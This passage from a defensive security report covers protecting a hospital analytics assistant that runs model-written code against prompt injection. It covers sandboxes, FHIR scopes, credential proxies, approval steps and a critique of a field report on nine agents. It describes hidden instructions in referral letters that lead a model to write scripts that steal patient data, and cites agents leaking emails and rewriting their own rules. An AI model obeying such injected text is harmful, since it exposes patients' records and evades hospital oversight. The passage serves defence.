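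A hospital can avoid most of these failures by putting a broad set of libraries in the image. When an analyst needs an unusual package, an administrator can check it, add it and release a new image. That might take a day instead of a few seconds, but it prevents a hostile letter from getting a malicious package installed by name.

Starting a new sandbox for every question also interrupts exploratory work. A researcher who has spent 20 minutes preparing a dataset doesn't want to repeat that work before drawing each chart. Readie can keep a sandbox open so that later requests in the same session can use its variables. A hospital could allow this with each sandbox limited to one user, one project and a set time. But hostile code from one question could affect the answers to later ones, so a sandbox should never pass from one user to another.

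Some research needs more data than a minimal extract contains. Looking for unexpected drug interactions may require many tables, and an imaging study may involve thousands of scans. For these projects, the hospital can copy an approved dataset into an isolated environment that has no network, higher limits and only the project's researchers as users. A successful attack could still expose or corrupt the project's data, but it wouldn't give the attacker access to the live record system.

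Staff time is probably the hardest constraint. A small hospital may have nobody who can maintain microVMs, and a badly configured sandbox can give false confidence. Hugging Face's documentation describes several hosted services that run the code outside the hospital. These services reduce the engineering work, but any data extract the script analyses also leaves the hospital, which would need a suitable contract and a lawful basis for sending it.

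If neither option is realistic, the hospital can do without model-written code. Many managers ask the same few kinds of question, such as how many patients missed a check or how long they waited. A developer can write a fixed function for each kind, and the model can fill in the condition, age range and dates. Gim and colleagues' system for testing clinical hypotheses similarly keeps execution in fixed pipelines. Staff could no longer ask anything they liked, and unusual questions would go back to an analyst.

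## Limiting what the code can reach

When fixed functions replace model-written code, a hostile letter can influence only the values the model fills in. This is a strict form of least privilege. A hospital that keeps model-written code can still apply the principle by limiting which records, passwords and network connections the code can reach.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which also set out complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access and not just the first. In the cohort assistant, the reporting database would check each query, even if the nurse signed in an hour ago. Zhang and colleagues also propose starting a new agent for each task, giving it only the data the task needs, and shutting it down afterwards.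 If an injection takes over such an agent, its control ends when the agent is shut down.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) gives a reason to limit an agent's permissions, even though it would be easier to grant broad ones and tell the model to use them carefully. The researchers tested four models in two modes. In each mode, every model faced 500 attacks, made by pairing each of 100 harmless requests with five injections. On average, 90.55% of the attacks succeeded when the agent chose one step at a time, and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary hostile letter would work. But in the step-by-step mode, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily more careful.

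*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) collected practitioners' advice on OpenClaw, the framework used in *Agents of Chaos*. Least-privilege access control made up 27% of the suggestions, more than any other defence, though this doesn't show how well it works.

Somebody also has to decide what permissions a task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a general-purpose agent has no developer to set its permissions for each task, only a user who describes the task in ordinary language and may know little about security. Hospital software usually has a narrower job. An administrator knows before installation that the cohort assistant counts patients and never prescribes, so they can set most of the limits once.

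### Fixed tools with typed arguments

A typed argument accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or a whole number. For the diabetes nurse's question, a developer could write a function with four arguments: a condition from a list, a minimum age, a type of check from another list, and a number of months. The function builds its own parameterised query. A hostile letter might still cause the model to pass the wrong condition, but none of the four arguments can contain a command.

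Two recent research environments use tools of this kind. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) provides clinician-verified tools that retrieve laboratory results, medication and other types of record for one patient at a time. It also has a sandboxed shell with the usual analysis libraries. A hospital that copied this arrangement would have to make sure that code in the shell couldn't bypass the tools and query the database directly.

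*PhysicianBench* (2026) has one set of tools that reads records through FHIR and another that creates medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. Because the sets are separate, a hospital could install a similar agent with only the tools that read records.

A program between the agent and its tools can tighten the limits for each task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe such a program. If a nurse asked for one patient's potassium, Progent could work like this:

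1. A language model reads the request and drafts a policy that allows the laboratory lookup with that patient's number.
2. Progent compares every tool call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, the language model may propose a change to the policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out the logical consequences of rules, determines whether the change would allow any more calls than before.
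5. If it wouldn't, Progent applies the change. If it would, somebody has to approve it first, unless the operator has chosen to refuse or accept all such changes automatically.

A hostile record could fool the model that drafts the policy, but it couldn't add a permission without triggering the approval in step 5. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks and attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents remained about as useful as before, and only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

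These results apply to tools whose names and arguments describe what they do. In the cohort assistant, the tool is "run this Python script" and its argument is the whole script. A rule that checks the script's text would be another language filter, with the same kinds of gaps as the filters in smolagents and n8n. A call can also satisfy every rule and still cause harm, for example if the agent is allowed to change doses and the model enters the wrong one.

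### Read-only and single-patient access to records

Health record systems can already limit what an application can do. *SMART App Launch*, a specification from HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, defines permissions called scopes. An application requests scopes when it connects, and the record system decides which to grant. Each scope specifies whose data it covers, which type of record, and which actions: create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) and search (s).

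| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| patient/Observation.rs | Reading and searching one patient's observations, such as laboratory results and vital signs |
| patient/*.rs | Reading and searching all of one patient's records |
| user/*.cruds | Reading, creating, changing and deleting anything that the signed-in user can |
| system/*.rs | Reading and searching all available records with no user present |

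Suppose a doctor opens a summarising assistant from a patient's record. The EHR sends the assistant the patient's identifier and an access token, and any patient-level scope on the token covers only that patient. If text in a letter in the record causes the model to request another patient's notes, the EHR refuses. It would also refuse that request from an attacker's code, because the check happens in the EHR. However, a server that many doctors use at once may hold many tokens, and code running on that server could collect them and read one patient's record with each.

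Developers can easily request too much access. The asterisk in a scope covers every type of record the system offers, including types that it adds later, such as genetic data. One of HL7's examples uses patient/*.cruds to read all of a patient's data, but that scope also permits changes and deletions. The scope patient/*.rs would be enough. A write permission can also be broader than its purpose, since an application that is allowed to add blood pressure readings can add other observations too.

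A scope can be narrower than a record type. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which applies FHIR to US health care, says applications should request only what they need and gives the example of a scope for one patient's laboratory results. It warns that such a scope covers every record with the chosen label, even those that also have other labels.

Scopes also depend on permissions that SMART doesn't define. If a consultant can open every record in the hospital, an assistant with user/*.cruds can do the same on the consultant's behalf. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that EHR connectors typically grant broad access, and gives the example of a documentation agent that drafts referral letters. It recommends applying the limits before the agent retrieves anything, because filtering the agent's output doesn't control what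 the agent has already seen.

The cohort assistant can't use a single-patient scope, because it compares many patients. The nightly copy from the EHR would need system-level scopes, limited to reading and to the necessary record types, such as system/Condition.rs for diagnoses. Even with these limits, an attacker who obtained the token could read every diagnosis in the hospital. A separate program on another machine should therefore do the copying and hold the token, so that neither the assistant nor its scripts can read it.

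### Keeping passwords and connections away from the agent

Credentials that expire quickly are less useful to a thief. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) recommends tying each credential to a task, so that a token for reading files in one task doesn't work in the next. SMART has a scope called offline_access that lets an application renew its access after the user has gone offline. An assistant that doctors use only during consultations doesn't need this scope.

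An expiring credential is a weak defence against code that can copy a database within a minute. Keeping the credential in a proxy, a separate program that adds it to each permitted request and passes the request on, is safer. The attacker's code then has no credential to steal, but it can still send requests through the proxy for as long as it runs. If the proxy accepts any query, the code can read the whole database. A proxy for the cohort assistant should therefore accept only the fixed queries and limit the number of rows returned.

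Egress control limits which outside addresses a program can contact. The cohort assistant's sandbox doesn't need to contact any, but its application server needs to contact the reporting database, the language model, and perhaps the hospital's login service. The hospital should enforce these limits on a separate firewall, because an attacker with full control of the server could switch off a firewall running on it.

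### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Permissions matter less if hostile text never reaches the model that uses them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. One of their six designs uses two models, and it could handle the cohort assistant's referral letters like this:

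1. The first model reads the letter. It has no tools and can only fill in a form with a diagnosis code from the hospital's list, an age and a sex.
2. An ordinary program checks each entry and rejects anything that isn't an allowed value.
3. The second model receives the nurse's question and the completed form, but never the letter. It writes the script.
4. The sandbox runs the script.

The letter's author could still cause a false diagnosis code, and the nurse would then get figures for the wrong group of patients, but the form has no space for an instruction. By contrast, in Lupinacci and colleagues' malware tests, the agent that read the document could send the second agent any command, which helps explain why dividing the work made those systems less safe.

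A form doesn't work for tasks that need the letter's own words. For those tasks, the second model can refer to the text by a label, such as "summary 1", without seeing it, and an ordinary program inserts the text at the end. Whoever reads the result still has to treat the inserted text as untrusted.

In another design, the model writes the whole program before anything reads the letter, so the letter can change the values the program handles but not the program's steps. To benefit from this, the cohort assistant would also have to keep the text of error messages away from the model.

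None of these designs protects against a hostile user, whose question goes straight to the model that writes the code. They are also somewhat less flexible. For example, a nurse could no longer ask the assistant to read a letter and decide which analysis to run.

### Human approval of changes

When clinical software has to change records, a person can check the changes first. Goh and colleagues give the example of a discharge assistant that drafts instructions and prepares medication changes but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or places a referral. They also recommend a separate check that each tool call is within the model's permitted scope. They describe their framework as conceptual, and nobody has yet validated it in a health system.

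Approval works best when it is rare and the person can judge the decision. A doctor can compare an old dose with a new one, but few nurses could spot a hostile line in a Python script. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Automatic approval by a model isn't a safe replacement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers have shown it can fail.

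If the discharge assistant's server holds a token that can change records, an attacker who runs code on that server can use the token directly and skip the approval screen. Approval protects records only if the EHR enforces it, or if a separate service holds the token and submits each change after a clinician confirms it.

### Nine agents at a healthcare technology company

The main field evidence about these controls comes from *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), a report on nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. The company's subsidiaries supply hospital networks with clinical AI, documentation software and patient engagement systems. Each agent used a Claude model and had its own virtual machine in Google's cloud. The agents' permitted connections suggest that they mostly worked on software development, operations and security, so they resemble the coding agents in the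 threat-model table more than the cohort assistant.

The first machine image, from 3 February 2026, had no firewall and no other hardening. An audit on 11 March found four high-severity problems:

- On one machine, a file that runs when a command shell starts exported 12 keys, including one for the code-hosting service GitHub and one for the company's access to language models.
- On the same machine, every account could read the settings file that contained the agent's stored credentials.
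- A second machine had the same fault in its settings file.
- A third machine exported a key for the language model service.

On the first machine, a single successful injection could have given an attacker all 12 keys. The company fixed the four problems on the day it found them, by removing the exported keys and restricting who could read the files. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys, which would have been necessary if anybody had already copied them. The clean-up also saved backups of the start-up files, which may still have contained the keys. Four medium-severity findings about credentials in other files remained open. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

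Maiti proposes four layers of defence:

1. **Isolation.** Each agent runs in a container with gVisor. This adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a reply from the model. Reading files in sequence takes about 20% to 40% longer.
2. **A credential proxy.** A second container holds the keys and adds them to requests. It also limits how often the agent can send requests, how large they can be and where they can go.
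3. **Egress control.** Each type of agent has its own list of permitted addresses. Development agents can reach the model provider, GitHub and a project management service, for example, while operations agents can reach the messaging services Slack and Telegram.
4. **Prompt integrity.** The framework attaches the sender's identity, the channel and the time to each message, and labels outside text as untrusted. Five standing rules tell the model, among other things, not to treat quoted text as a command.

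### Testing the claim that nine of eleven attacks are covered

Maiti compares these layers with the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* and claims direct protection against nine, but claims all eleven in the abstract. Maiti's table shows direct protection against eight and partial protection against a ninth. Of the other two, one concerns the model provider's behaviour, which is outside the scope of the design, and the other describes helpful cooperation between agents, which needs no defence.

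More importantly, Maiti bases the claim on matching each attack with a control that ought to stop it, and reports no attempt to repeat the attacks against protected agents. Maiti also says that labels on untrusted text made the agents less likely to follow injected instructions in tests, but gives no figures.

Several of the matches look doubtful. In the first case study, an agent reset its own email program. An agent inside gVisor could do the same, because the email program would be inside gVisor too. In another case study, an agent gave a stranger details of 124 emails. A list of permitted addresses wouldn't prevent that if the stranger asked through a permitted channel. An attacker could also receive stolen data through an account on GitHub or Telegram, which some of the agents are allowed to contact.

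Defence against two of the eight attacks depends entirely on the fourth layer, which Maiti calls the most brittle. In one, a stranger used the owner's display name, and the other involved a document that an outsider could edit. The sender details should help with the first if the model relies on them. The standing rules are weaker because OpenClaw lets the agent rewrite the file that stores them.

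The company also hadn't finished building the full design, which the paper calls its "current migration target". The newest machine image, from 9 March, had a firewall, a log of outgoing connections and a filter on website names, but no gVisor, credential proxy or list of permitted addresses for each agent. The paper describes a 90-day deployment, although its dated steps cover only 36 days. Its evidence from production therefore mainly covers the discovery and repair of badly stored keys, and doesn't show how the four layers perform together.

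The agent that carried out the audit, another OpenClaw agent named Tony, is itself a risk. It has remote access to all nine machines and permission to manage the audit logs. Tony reads files that the other agents can write, so a malicious instruction in one of them could reach the most powerful agent in the fleet. Maiti acknowledges the danger. The company limits Tony's rights in the cloud and records its actions in logs that Tony can't alter, but these logs help only after an attack. Maiti suggests an ordinary scanner as one alternative. A scanner would have been enough for the four serious findings, since a short fixed script can search for exported keys and check file permissions.

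Maiti is an executive at Commure, a healthcare technology company, and runs another company, nFactor Technologies, so has an interest in presenting the design as a success. That makes the description of the starting state more credible, since it reflects badly on the company. According to the paper, its configurations and audit tools are open source, so other organisations could run the missing attack tests.

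### Legal duties behind the controls

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) already covers software that acts on its own. The eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, the current text of the regulation, requires hospitals and their contractors to give access to electronic health information only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights to it. They must also record and examine activity in systems that contain the information, and protect the information in transit. Maiti links the credential proxy and isolation to limiting access, logging to recording and examining activity, and egress control to protecting information in transit. The rule doesn't require any of these technologies by name.

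A stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule, which the US health department proposed on 27 December 2024, is still pending (HHS, *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*). It would require inventories of technology, a penetration test every year and annual written confirmation that contractors have certain safeguards in place, according to Higgins and Hafkey's (2026) *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. Becker's Hospital Review's *The hospital cyber crackdown explained* reports that the proposal would also require network segmentation, which separates parts of a network from each other, and that hospitals could no longer opt out of measures that the current rule lets them judge unreasonable for their circumstances.

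The department had planned to finish in May 2026 but now projects July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates can change. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* reports that the department's autumn agenda kept the July date. The HIPAA rule the department published in November 2026 covers privacy and patients' access to their records and doesn't change the Security Rule.

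Amanna and Shinde (2025) note in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* that software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices would then apply, although Maiti observes that it doesn't address autonomous agents. The cohort assistant's patient counts seem unlikely to make it a device. Its answers about how similar patients have fared are more likely to, particularly if doctors use them to choose a treatment.

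In the European Union, Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires data protection by design and by default. Amanna and Shinde, of Google Cloud, interpret this as a duty to build privacy protections into a system from the start. Read-only scopes and minimal extracts are ways to do that.

### One attack under four designs

Suppose a nurse gives the cohort assistant a referral letter that contains hidden text. The text gets the model to write a script that collects other patients' data and sends it to an outside server. The injection succeeds in all four cases below, and only the hospital's controls differ.

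| Controls | Patient data the script can read | Can it send the data out? | What can remain after the script ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All uploaded letters and the whole reporting database | Yes | Malware on the application server |
| Sandbox only | All uploaded letters and the whole reporting database | Yes | A stolen database password |
| Restricted permissions only | The extract for the nurse's question, and any files that the hospital forgot to protect | No direct connection | A hidden program that waits for later extracts |
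| Both | The extract for the nurse's question | No | Nothing, unless the script escapes |

**With no controls**, the script runs under the service account on the application server. The attacker gets every uploaded letter and the whole reporting database. The script can also install malware that gives the attacker lasting control of whatever the service account can reach. The attacker could then read new letters as they arrive, change the answers that other staff receive and try to break into other hospital servers. The live EHR isn't directly exposed, because the database holds only a nightly copy.

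**Sandbox only.** The hospital runs each script in a fresh microVM but changes nothing else. The script still queries the reporting database itself, so the microVM contains the database password and has a network connection. It also has access to the letters folder and the internet. The attacker gets the same patient data as before, plus a password that works until somebody changes it. The application server is safe unless the script escapes the microVM, and any malware in the microVM is deleted with it. While the script runs, though, it can use the network connection to attack other machines in the hospital.

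**Restricted permissions only.** A fixed query fetches a minimal extract, and the script runs on the application server under a separate account. That account can read the extract but not the letters or any passwords, and a firewall rule blocks its connections. The script can read the ages and eye examination dates of patients with type 2 diabetes but can't send them anywhere. It could leave behind a hidden program, running under the same account, that reads the extracts for later questions and alters the results. If the server's kernel has an unpatched flaw, the script might also use it to take over the machine. The attacker would then have everything from the first case, except any connections that a separate firewall still blocks.

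The baseline design for the cohort assistant uses both limits and runs the script in a fresh sandbox that holds only the extract. The letter's author receives no data, but the script can still return a false result, such as a count so low that the clinic offers too few eye appointments. If the script escaped the sandbox, it would reach a runner machine that also has no passwords, and a separate firewall would still block its outbound connections.

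Against this attacker, restricting data and connections helps more than the sandbox does. A hospital that can't do everything at once could start with the extract and the firewall, then add the sandbox to protect the server and later users.

An attacker who has stolen a nurse's account can see the assistant's answers. Even with both kinds of control, the attacker could use a script to put rows from the extract into a table that the assistant displays, and could collect more with each question. Limiting the size of each answer would slow this down, and logging who asked what would help the hospital notice it.
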